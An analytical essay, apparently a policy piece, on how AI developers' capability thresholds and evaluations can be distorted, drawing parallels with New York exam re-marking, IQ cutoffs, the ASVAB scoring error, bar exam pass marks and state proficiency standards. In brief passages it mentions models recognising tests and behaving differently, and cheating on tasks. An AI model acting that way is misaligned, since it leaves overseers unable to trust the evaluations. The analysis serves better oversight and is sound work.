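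It is also hard to tell what caused an acceleration. A company can make faster progress because it hired more people, bought more chips or had a good idea, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without AI. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth in this score rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate, if the trend changes at the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributed the gains of Mythos Preview, for example, to causes other than AI-accelerated research. That may be correct, but outsiders would need to know a lot about how Anthropic built the model to check it.

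The ratio of 1.86 also depends on where the analyst decides the trend changed, and a point on this index is not a unit of research progress. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 1.86 as just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.

Finally, it takes time to find out whether an acceleration will last. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 1.7 times as fast. Leaving out any one model could move the newer estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A developer that waited for proof of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress might have to wait through several more models, each of which could help build the next.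 Anthropic's policy avoids this delay by also covering a doubling that the company expects, but the verdict then depends on a forecast.

### Surveys, speed-up tasks and time horizons

Because nobody can measure the acceleration directly, developers use indirect indicators. Anthropic has relied heavily on asking its own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work alone had saturated, so it based its conclusion primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of the staff could plausibly disagree.

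Staff who used Opus 4.5 heavily also reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. In comments reproduced in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these self-reports were too high, and thought that Anthropic had published very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration in the near future. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview, according to the news site gentic.news.

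The median of 4 describes how much more productive people think AI makes them, while the threshold of 2 applies to the speed of research progress as a whole, so a median above 2 doesn't show that the threshold has been reached. If AI makes people four times as productive at some research tasks, Amdahl's law implies that the whole process goes twice as fast only if those tasks take up at least two-thirds of it. People may also count work that they would not have bothered to do without AI, which raises their output more than it raises progress. They may also overestimate the benefit. Anthropic found that several early claims of large gains from Mythos Preview did not hold up.

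Speed-up tasks use a measurement instead of opinions. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the fraction of the original training time saved, so 50% means that training runs twice as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times as fast. However, doubling the speed of one training program does not by itself double the speed of research, and OpenAI notes that a small setup like this does not demonstrate the ability to design and run the largest training runs.

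OpenAI's debugging test is closer to everyday research. It consists of 41 real faults from the company's experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to fixing 32 of them. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High capability. With so few faults, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, and fixing one more would have added 2.4 points. A score only slightly below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence that Astra's ability was below it.

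One advantage of time horizons is that outsiders can measure them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. But a longer horizon shows only that models can work alone for longer. It doesn't show that AI caused the improvement or that research has become faster. The result can also change greatly depending on how METR scores cheating. Anthropic similarly says that public benchmarks in general can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

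That leaves the most important evidence with the companies that have the strongest interest in the result. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the threshold for acceleration. That conclusion is compatible with Claude writing most of the company's code and with staff reporting that they produce several times as much, but the same indicators would also be compatible with a company having crossed the threshold without yet noticing.

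Judgment may be the most important remaining bottleneck, and there is some evidence that models are improving at it. In one Anthropic comparison described by gentic.news, the best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This does not show that the model could lead a research team, because choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which projects are worth starting. But it suggests that developers should not assume the need for human judgment will limit the overall pace of research for long.

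Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some research projects to teams that work without its latest model, and comparing how long the projects take. This would measure the effect of AI on whole projects, including the time people spend checking its work. But the teams without the model would probably fall behind, and the comparison still would not show how fast the company as a whole would progress if every team worked without it.

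## How scores change once a decision depends on them

AI companies hold the best evidence about their own models, and they also have the most to gain or lose from the decisions based on it. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell also mentioned rumours that staff gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger.

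Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. For example, if a central bank restricts one kind of money because its growth has predicted inflation, people may switch to other kinds, and the restricted kind then stops predicting inflation even though nobody has cheated.

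### Too many scores of 65

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents exams, show how large the distortion can be. They cover five core subjects and are scored from 0 to 100. Students who scored at least 65 on all five earned a Regents diploma, and 55 was enough for a lesser diploma that the state gradually withdrew. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, and in mathematics and science they had to re-mark any exam that scored between 60 and 64.

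Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. The distribution of scores was smooth except around the two cutoffs, where too few scores fell just below each cutoff and too many fell at or just above it.

To estimate how many scores teachers had altered, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the cutoffs. The curve then predicted how many exams should have received those scores. An altered exam leaves two traces, one missing below the line and one extra above it, so they averaged the two counts:

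altered exams = ½ × [(expected − actual, just below the line) + (actual − expected, at or just above it)]

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams between 60 and 64 and 200 at exactly 65, but the actual numbers are 580 and 640. Then 420 exams are missing and 440 are extra, and averaging the two gives an estimate of 430 raised scores. With the real data, the method implied that teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or nearly 6% of all core exams.

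The second marking seems to have done more than correct honest mistakes. Fair corrections would have lowered some scores too, and in mathematics and science almost all the extra exams were at exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more essay point usually added four points to the final score, so a single generous mark could turn a 63 into a 67. A 60 needed two generous marks to reach 65, and teachers seem to have altered those exams less often. City pupils in lower grades also took high-stakes tests with cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores did not pile up at the cutoffs.

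The evidence suggests that teachers were not altering scores to protect their schools or their pay. They altered about 60% of marginal scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began rating schools on the results, and about 42% afterwards. In a randomised experiment, teachers altered slightly fewer marginal scores at schools that were offered bonuses for better results (41%) than at schools that were not (44%). Dee and colleagues think the teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing, although they can't prove it. Students with a disciplinary record or many absences were less likely to benefit.

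The practice ended after newspapers reported it in February 2011. In May the state banned schools from re-marking exams that had fallen just short, and the city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools graded the exams. The table shows the share of scores around 65 that teachers changed.

| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
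| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the trial schools only | 0.4%, indistinguishable from zero | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban stopped most of the alterations, and central marking stopped the rest. The data can't show whether central marking alone would have been enough.

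Having their scores raised by teachers made students about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school. It also made them about 10 points less likely to take the courses for an advanced diploma, apparently because students who had to study and retake the exam learned the basics better. The second estimate is less certain, with a standard error of about 5 points. Raising scores therefore helped some students and held others back, and a teacher marking a particular exam could not easily have known which would happen.

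### Drawing out a model's best performance

A New York teacher could change a verdict with one essay point. An AI developer can change one by how hard it works on elicitation, and it usually benefits from the lower score. *Common Elements*, METR's comparison of company policies, and the Frontier Model Forum describe similar techniques, which evaluators can combine roughly as follows:

1. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" versions.
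2. They improve the prompts, for instance by including worked examples or asking the model to reason in steps.
3. They add tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, and "scaffolding", which is software that organises a long task or lets several copies of the model work together.
4. They give the model more computing time and more attempts.
5. They train it further on the kind of task in the test. This matters most if outsiders could do the same, either because the developer allows it or because someone has stolen the weights.

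Some of these changes have large effects. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, switching from the ordinary version to Daybreak Blue raised the share of exploit requests completed from 2.4% to 92%, largely because the ordinary version refuses such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Irregular's long attack tasks more than doubles if a task counts as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds.

Future improvements in prompting, tools and training are harder to quantify, since people outside the company will keep inventing them after the release. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic admitted that it had no metric for their effect, so it used six months of accumulated improvements as the trigger for new tests. For the same reason, OpenAI's framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

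If a test result is only a lower bound, a high score can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score can't show that it hasn't unless the developer also has reason to believe that an attacker could not do much better. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the evaluators' effort to the money and skill of the attackers in question. This seems right, but the developer has to guess who those attackers will be, and they might be anyone from a novice using only common tools to a government retraining a stolen model.

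### Low scores without false numbers

Suppose a developer's cutoff is success on 50% of a set of attack tasks, and its model has a 30% chance of solving each task in one attempt. With one attempt per task, the model scores about 30%. With three independent attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, it scores 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. Both scores are accurate, but only the second is above the cutoff. Unless the developer has fixed the number of attempts beforehand, it can report the lower score without falsifying anything.

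A developer can also stop checking once it gets a score it likes. New York's teachers rechecked exams just below the cutoff but not those just above it. A developer would do much the same if it looked for faults in the test whenever a score was alarmingly high but accepted every low score. The Frontier Model Forum says that an unexpectedly low score may also warrant more testing.

All of this can happen without bad faith. The teachers seem to have acted out of kindness, and evaluators may do too little for equally ordinary reasons, such as a launch date. According to the Forum's 2025 report, when a model is near a threshold, testing it for the abilities an attacker lacks takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results raise questions.

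Some rules give developers more reason to test lightly. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, first compares its models with other companies' models on relevant benchmarks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes its rule that a G42 model counts as below a capability threshold if it scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. A low score caused by poor elicitation at this stage could therefore let G42 skip the more detailed tests.

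Outsiders would also find the distortion much harder to detect than in New York. The researchers there had 1.6 million exams, enough to see a gap below the cutoff and a spike above it. A developer might test a handful of models in a year, so even if it nudged every score to just below its cutoff, there would be too few scores to form a visible spike.

### Margins and retests

One remedy is for developers to write down their methods before testing, including the number of attempts and how they will score the answers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this prevents them from adjusting the criteria afterwards. It also warns that evaluators often find flaws in a new test only while running it, so a rigid plan could force them to keep using a bad test. Developers could still change the plan and publish both versions and the reason for the change.

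Developers can also set the cut score below the threshold to leave room for better elicitation later. Suppose the threshold is a true success rate of 60% and the test has 100 unrelated questions. To keep the chance of missing a model at exactly 60% below 5%, the developer must add safeguards at any score of 52% or more. If it also expects better elicitation to add 8 percentage points before the next test, the cut score falls to 44%.

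The margin causes more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 48%, which better techniques would raise only to 56%, would never reach the threshold, but it would still score at least 44% and trigger the safeguards about four times in five. The 8 points are a guess, so a developer that wants a high cutoff can assume that elicitation will improve slowly. If the developer publishes its margin, critics can at least challenge that assumption.

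A developer can leave a smaller margin if it tests again before techniques have improved much. Companies have chosen different intervals:

| Rule, as of December 2025 | When the company tests again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | After a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of improvements in training and elicitation |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
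| Microsoft | At least every six months, with deeper tests if the first ones show frontier capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, a fourfold rise would take seven to eight months, so Anthropic's six-month limit would usually have come first.

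Anthropic compared each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, a series of threefold increases would never have triggered a new assessment, even though three of them amount to a 27-fold increase.

Fixed intervals take staff time even when little has changed, and they can miss a sudden improvement. Google DeepMind's rule avoids the first problem, but a company employee has to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "material". The EU's Code of Practice limits this discretion somewhat by requiring an updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, and elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art". A single quick test with no tools would be hard to defend under that standard.

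### Outside evaluators and secret questions

Most leading developers already separate the people who test models from those who build them, but New York's experience suggests that this may not be enough. Teachers there marked exams from their own school, though not necessarily those of their own students. A small amount of score manipulation continued even after the state banned re-marking, and it stopped when the graders came from outside the school.

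Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and want independent auditors to choose their own measures and see confidential information. They write that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use such information. For example, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

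An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is therefore only partly like a teacher from another school. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would stop companies from picking an auditor because it is likely to give a favourable report. Their proposal has four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might get more work if companies adopted the plan, but the parallel with New York supports their central point.

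Outside evaluation also has drawbacks. Auditors need time before a release, few people have the necessary expertise, and each person with access to a model's internals is another possible route for theft. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, even when the evaluator is independent.

Secret test questions address the opposite distortion, scores that are too high. When test items are public, a model may have memorised the answers, much like the pupils in Texarkana. The audits of SWE-bench Verified found such memorisation. Secret questions reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check them for faults, and evaluators have to keep replacing them in case they leak. They also don't help when a developer doesn't try hard enough to elicit the model's abilities.

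An inflated score on a test of dangerous ability can lead to unnecessary safeguards, but it can also cause a developer to miss that a new model has crossed a capability threshold. This can happen because developers often compare a new model with an older one that they consider safe. Suppose the older model can solve 50% of the problems but scores 60% because it has memorised some answers. A new model that has memorised nothing and solves 55% would look weaker, although it is more capable, and the developer could then skip further tests.

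## How cutoffs for people have been moved, and what followed

An organisation can change its verdicts on people by moving the cutoff, without changing the scores. American schools, licensing bodies and sports officials have done this repeatedly since the 1970s, and the armed forces once did it by accident. Each time, many people got a different verdict although their abilities had not changed.

### Intellectual disability: from 85 to 70

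In 1961 the main US professional association for intellectual disability, which it then called mental retardation, set the upper IQ limit for the diagnosis at 85, one standard deviation below average. In 1973 it lowered the limit to 70, two standard deviations below average, which Florida later treated as decisive in death-penalty cases. J. D. Smith's *Social Constructions of Mental Retardation* reports that this change cut the share of people who could be diagnosed from almost 16% to about 2.25%. In a population of 210 million, the difference is nearly 29 million people. The State of Minnesota's *The 1970s* reports Burton Blatt's comment that the new definition had "cured" millions.

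Most of those people had never received the diagnosis, because it also required difficulties with everyday skills. The National Academies' *The Relationship of Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior* notes that studies usually found the condition in 1% to 1.5% of the population, and never close to 5%.

The association dropped the group scoring between 70 and 85 mainly because racial minorities were over-represented in it and because people had become uneasy about the effects of the label. A 1975 federal law on special education used the new definition, so fewer pupils qualified for help.

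California had made a similar change in 1970. It barred schools from putting pupils in special classes for the "educable mentally retarded" if they scored higher than two standard deviations below the mean, and required schools to retest all pupils already there. Peckham (1979), in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal ruling on IQ testing in the state's schools, reported that enrolment in these classes fell from 57,148 in 1968–69 to 19,289 in 1976–77. The cutoff was not the only cause, because California had also reduced the financial incentive to fill the classes, required parents' consent and, in January 1975, suspended IQ testing for placement altogether. But enrolment had already halved by that school year.

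Black pupils made up about 25% of these classes at the beginning and end of the period, but only about 10% of all pupils. Their share of the classes was 17% in 1976–77 according to federal figures, so it may have fallen somewhat. Lowering a cutoff on a biased test can make over-representation worse. Suppose bias lowers one group's average from 100 to 90. With the cutoff at 85, 37% of that group fall below it, compared with 16% of everyone else, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. With the cutoff at 70, the shares are 9% and 2.3%, a ratio of 4 to 1. Far fewer children receive the label at the lower cutoff, but a larger share of them come from the group the test is biased against.

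Meyers (1975), in *Correlates of Success in Transition of MR To Regular Class*, followed up 1,711 California pupils whom schools had reassessed between 1969 and 1972. The study found no difference, at the time of the original placement, between the pupils who later left the category and those who stayed. Those who left did nearly as well as regular-class pupils of the same sex and ethnicity, but both groups were several grade levels behind. Many of the pupils who left probably didn't belong in the special classes but still needed extra help, which the new cutoff made harder to get.

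Some children may have received help under another label. NCES's *Children 3 to 21 years old served* (2009) shows that the number of US pupils in the intellectual-disability category fell from 961,000 in 1976–77 to 534,000 in 1990–91. Over the same period, the number with specific learning disabilities rose from 796,000 to 2,129,000. The increase was about three times the fall, so most of it must have had other causes.

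In 1977 the association allowed clinicians to diagnose people who scored up to 10 points above 70 if they had marked difficulties with everyday skills, and in 1992 it changed the limit to "approximately 70 to 75". Raising the cutoff from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the share of people whose IQ is low enough for a diagnosis, from 2.7% to 5.5%. States also set their own IQ limits for special education, from about 69 to 80, so a child could gain or lose the label by moving to another state.

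### An error in the US military's entrance test

In January 1976 the US armed forces adopted a single entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The services converted each recruit's number of correct answers into a percentile, which shows how the recruit compares with a reference population. Their conversion table was wrong. CNA, the research organisation that found the error, reports in *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* that recruits received scores 15 to 17 points too high. If the minimum was the 30th percentile, a recruit at the 14th could pass.

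The Defense Department doubted that its test could be so wrong and ordered follow-up studies, which confirmed the finding. By then the services had recruited about 360,000 people whom a correct table would have excluded. CNA's analyst also found that some recruiters had coached applicants on the test, which raised scores further. The official minimum had not changed, so anyone who looked only at the written rule would have thought standards were the same.

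*Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery*, an Army report, says that the corrected scale took effect on 1 October 1980 and restored the scores' original meaning, which dated from 1950. The services could make this correction only because they could still compare the new test with the older scale.

Unlike the GRE studies, the error let researchers see how people below the cutoff did. Laurence and Ramsberger studied its consequences together with those of Project 100,000, a 1960s programme that deliberately admitted men who scored below the usual standard. Some of the men remembered their service fondly and may have benefited from it. But many low-scoring veterans were later worse off, economically and socially, than comparable men who had never served.

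This is evidence against the claim that military service prepares such recruits for success in civilian life. It is much weaker evidence about whether the cutoff was in the right place, because a soldier can do his job well and still earn little after he leaves. To judge the cutoff, the services needed to know how test scores related to job performance. They had mostly compared scores with training results, and in 1980 they began a joint project to measure job performance directly.

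### College athletes

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sport, has for decades required new athletes to meet academic standards. One rule, Proposition 48, followed complaints that colleges were recruiting athletes who had little chance of graduating. The table shows how the requirements changed for Division I, the highest level of competition.

| First-year students from | Average grade in core high-school courses | Minimum SAT score |
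|---|---|---|
| 1986 (Proposition 48) | 2.0 out of 4 | 700 |
| 1996 (Proposition 16) | 2.5 | 820 |
| | 2.0 | 1010 |
| 2003 | 3.55 | 400, the lowest possible score |
| 2023 | 2.3 | None |

Proposition 48 was a conjunctive rule, because good grades could not make up for a test score below 700. Proposition 16 introduced a sliding scale, which was partly compensatory because higher grades could offset a somewhat lower score. The 2003 version extended the scale so that a low test score no longer ruled out anyone with high grades.

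The test's owner had rescaled the SAT in the meantime, so the new cutoff of 820 was about equal to the old cutoff of 700. Proposition 16 was still stricter for students with weak grades, since someone with a 2.0 average now needed 1010.

Graduation rates rose among athletes who entered under Proposition 48. This doesn't show that the rule helped anyone graduate, because excluding the students with the lowest scores would raise the rate even if nobody else did better.

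In *Cureton v. NCAA* (1999), a federal trial court ruled that the NCAA had not justified the effect of its minimum test score on Black athletes. An appeals court reversed the ruling later that year, finding that the federal anti-discrimination rules in question did not cover the NCAA. The appeals court did not decide whether the cutoff was justified.

The pandemic ended the NCAA's standardized-test requirement in practice before the association voted in January 2023 to drop it permanently. Hosick's *Divisions I and II extend COVID-19 initial-eligibility policies* quotes an NCAA official who said that many test centres were closed or had limited capacity. According to BestColleges' *NCAA Will No Longer Require Standardized Testing*, the recommendation to drop the requirement came from a task force that reviewed the rules as part of the NCAA's plan for racial equity. Higher Ed Dive reported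 a different reason from the chair of the Division I Council, who said that some colleges had stopped requiring tests, so the same standards should apply to athletes.

Neither reason depends on how well test scores predict whether athletes graduate. The waiver could have provided evidence on that, but no student who entered under it had been in college for four years when the NCAA voted. The first class under the permanent rule will normally graduate in 2027. Even then the effect may be small, because athletes still need test scores for some colleges and scholarships.

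### California's bar exam

Law graduates must pass the bar exam to practise in California. In February 2017 the state's Supreme Court ordered a study of the pass rates, including whether the pass mark of 1440 protected the public, according to the State Bar of California's *Report to the Admissions and Education Committee* (2017). That September, the State Bar gave the court the options of lowering the mark to 1414, lowering it to 1390 or leaving it unchanged. It identified the main issues as public protection, access to justice and diversity in the profession. The court kept the mark at 1440 while research continued, according to the State Bar's *California Bar Examination Studies*.

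In March 2020 the State Bar published a simulation of how many past candidates would have passed with cut scores of 1300, 1330, 1350 and 1390. The court chose 1390 that July. It did not apply the new cut score to earlier exams, so a score of 1400 was a fail in February and a pass in October.

The old mark had excluded some groups far more than others. *California is easing its bar exam score* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported that among first-time candidates from nationally accredited law schools, 51.7% of white graduates passed, compared with 42.2% of Asian, 32.6% of Latino and 5% of Black graduates. *California’s High Bar Exam Cut Score Is Failing Communities of Color*, from the Impact Fund, which had campaigned for the change, cited projections that a mark of 1390 would increase the number of people passing by 20.3% overall and 40.4% among Black candidates.

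These percentages make the effect on the gap look larger than it is. If 45% of all candidates and 25% of Black candidates passed at 1440, the projected increases would bring those rates to 54.1% and 35.1%, narrowing the gap only from 20 points to 19. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) found that pass rates would still differ significantly by race at 1390. One of the racial gaps it measured was 27.4 points at 1440 and would have been 14.5 points at 1300.

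More people passed after the change. The October 2020 pass rate was 60.7%, the highest since July 2008, according to Tipping the Scales' *States Weigh Lowering Bar Exam Cut Score*. The February rate rose from 26.8% in 2020 to 37.2% in 2021, when 1,151 candidates passed. At the 2020 rate, about 830 would have passed. The new pass mark probably explains most of the difference, but the pandemic also changed how candidates prepared for and took the exam, and perhaps who took it.

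It is harder to tell whether the lower mark has led to worse lawyers. *Examining the California Cut Score* compared states with different pass marks and found no relationship between the mark and the number of complaints, formal charges or disciplinary actions against lawyers. This suggests that a high pass mark doesn't prevent much misconduct. But a lawyer can be incompetent without facing discipline, and states differ in how actively they investigate complaints. A better test would compare California lawyers who scored between 1390 and 1439 with those who scored just above 1440, after both groups had practised for several years.

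After serious problems with the February 2025 exam, a California State Bar committee recommended a minimum raw score of 534, although a testing specialist had recommended 560 to keep pass rates in line with earlier February exams. Bloomberg Law's *Lower California February Bar Pass Score Gets Committee Nod* (2025) noted that passing normally requires a scaled score of 1390 and that it was unclear how the new raw score would translate. If 534 became the new equivalent of 1390, the published standard would stay the same, but candidates would need fewer points to pass. Unlike the military, the committee acted openly and had a reason, since candidates had taken the exam under unfair conditions.

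### A medical exam without scores

Step 1, the first part of the US Medical Licensing Examination, used to give students a three-digit score as well as a pass or fail. Licensing required only a pass, but hospitals used the score to screen applicants for residencies, the training posts for new doctors. In January 2022 the exam's sponsors stopped reporting the score. *Objective Measures Needed*, a survey of dermatology residency directors, describes the aim as reducing the exam's role in screening, so that medical schools could teach future doctors instead of preparing them for a test.

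After the change, hospitals largely turned to the score on Step 2, a later exam on clinical knowledge. Murphy reports in *Step 2 scores decoded* that this score has become more important and is now a key indicator of how many interview invitations a student will receive, but that it does not measure how effective a doctor the student will become.

In a survey by the National Resident Matching Program, which matches applicants with hospitals, 90% of residency directors still considered a Step 1 pass when deciding whom to interview (NRMP, 2024). When they ranked applicants after the interviews, 89% considered interpersonal skills. Directors therefore use exam results to screen applicants before interviews, much as some graduate departments used GRE scores.

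After the sponsors stopped reporting numerical scores for Step 1, residency programmes still needed a way to narrow down their applicants, and a pass that nearly all applicants have is little help. Relying on Step 2 scores instead may still have done some good, because Step 2 tests clinical knowledge, which is closer to a new doctor's work than the basic science in Step 1. But students take Step 2 later, so they have less time to recover from a bad result before they apply.

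### School proficiency in Oklahoma and Illinois

US states decide what score makes a pupil "proficient" on their school tests. Oklahoma raised its cutoff in 2017 to close what officials called the "honesty gap", the difference between pupils' results on state tests and on others, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). In 2024 it lowered the cutoff, and officials did not mention this when they announced better results. State records obtained by a local news organisation showed that, without the change, results would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly lower, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*.

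A state commission restored the 2023 cutoff in 2025. The State of Oklahoma's *Understanding Oklahoma’s 2025 Assessment Results* (2025) warned that fewer pupils would count as proficient but explained that this did not mean they had learned less. KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025) reported that 27% of third-graders were at least proficient in reading. Within two years, parents had seen pupils' performance appear to improve and then fall sharply, and the moves in the cutoff explain much of both changes.

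Illinois lowered its proficiency cutoffs more openly in August 2025. Its board published an account of how 147 teachers judged the difficulty of test questions and a technical committee gave advice. The minimum score for proficiency in third-grade mathematics fell from 750 to 732. Wells (2025) reported in *Illinois Lowers Proficiency Benchmarks on State Tests* that the new cutoffs would raise the share of proficient pupils from 41% to 53% in English and from 28% to 38% in mathematics. If scores follow a bell curve, these shares would rise by the same amount if the cutoffs had stayed put and every pupil had improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points on an IQ scale.

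Chalkbeat's *More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show* (2025) reports that 52% of students were proficient in English and 38% in mathematics in the first results under the new cutoffs. The state's projections probably came from applying the new cutoffs to the previous year's tests. If so, English proficiency fell by one percentage point and mathematics proficiency did not change, although both rates were much higher than the previous year's published figures, which used the old cutoffs.

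The Illinois Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued in *Virginia raises bar for students while Illinois hides struggles* that the old cutoff had not needed correcting. In 2024, the state test and NAEP both rated 30% of fourth-graders and 33% of eighth-graders proficient in reading. This is good evidence that the old cutoff matched NAEP's, but it doesn't show that NAEP's cutoff is the right one for a state. Jill Underly, Wisconsin's schools superintendent, defended her state's move away from NAEP by saying that NAEP's "proficient" level is extremely high and goes beyond grade-level knowledge.

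Illinois also tied its ACT cutoff to what colleges require. The Illinois State Board of Education's *New Assessment Performance Levels Presentation* gives examples for English. A score of 18 gets a student into the composition course at one university, while another requires 23 to excuse a student from its writing placement test. These requirements give the cutoff a basis outside the school system, but they still leave a range of several points in which to set it.

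Moving a cutoff makes it difficult to compare results across years, whether or not the new cutoff is better. Wisconsin moved its cutoffs and renamed its levels, and one school official told his board that comparing 2023 with 2024 was "like apples to apple juice", according to Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024).

### What separates a justified change from a convenient one

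A justified change starts with evidence about the right question. California's simulation helped predict who would pass at 1390, but it could not show whether those people would be good lawyers. The comparison of disciplinary records addressed that more directly, but its final version is from November 2020, four months after the court's decision. The NCAA could have extended its waiver until the first athletes had graduated. Delay also does harm, because an unnecessarily high cutoff excludes competent people every year. An organisation that can't wait can still decide beforehand what evidence would make it reverse the change.

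Whoever moves a cutoff should also publish a specific reason before anyone sees the results, so that outsiders can check the change against it. The disability association wanted to reduce racial over-representation, so outsiders could use California's figures to show that a lower cutoff might not achieve this. The aim of the Step 1 change was also clear enough to check, and surveys found that hospitals had turned to a different score. Oklahoma gave no reason in 2024, so people could not discuss the change until a journalist found it.

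Finally, the organisation should keep reporting results against the old cutoff for several years. This usually takes little extra work, because a state that has every pupil's score can count how many are above 750 as easily as how many are above 732. It would also remove most of the benefit of lowering a cutoff for convenience, since officials could not present the higher pass rate as better teaching. The Step 1 sponsors made this harder for outsiders to check when they stopped reporting scores.

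These conditions apply to raising a cutoff as well as lowering it. A new administration that raises the cutoff in its first year starts from low results, which make later ones look better, like the rumoured low first scores in Texarkana. The conditions don't determine where the cutoff should be. Oklahoma's 2024 cutoff may have been as defensible as the one that replaced it, but officials had given parents no way to tell a lower standard from better reading.

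## How AI capability thresholds have been rewritten

AI developers revise their capability thresholds more often than most schools revise their cutoffs. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. A developer can also change what happens to a model without moving a threshold, by no longer tracking an ability, weakening the safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold, or withdrawing its promise to stop.

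### Changes since 2023

The table lists the main changes by three developers. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 appears as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it.

| Date | Document | What changed | Effect on the line | How close the newest model was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | First policy | New | No Claude model received the stricter safeguards until May 2025 |
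| December 2023 | OpenAI, draft | Four levels, from "low" to "critical" | New | Below High |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research | New | Google thought the risks were beyond the models of the time |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Separate lists of capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires | Redefined | As in 2023 |
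| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Two thresholds for automated research instead of one; a new one for help to state weapons programmes | Split; added | Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts' average on a virology test but kept the ordinary safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a list for further research; autonomy divided into three; "low" and "medium" removed | Dropped; demoted; split | OpenAI's deep research was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats |
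| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Required security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Threshold unchanged; safeguard lowered | Claude Opus 4, released that month, was the first model to need this security |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Thresholds for harmful manipulation and misalignment | Added | Ten months later, Google could not rule out several thresholds for Gemini 4 Argon |
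| February to July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | Pledge to pause replaced; entry-level research threshold gone; weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Dropped; raised; narrowed | Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most tests of working alone; placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than before |
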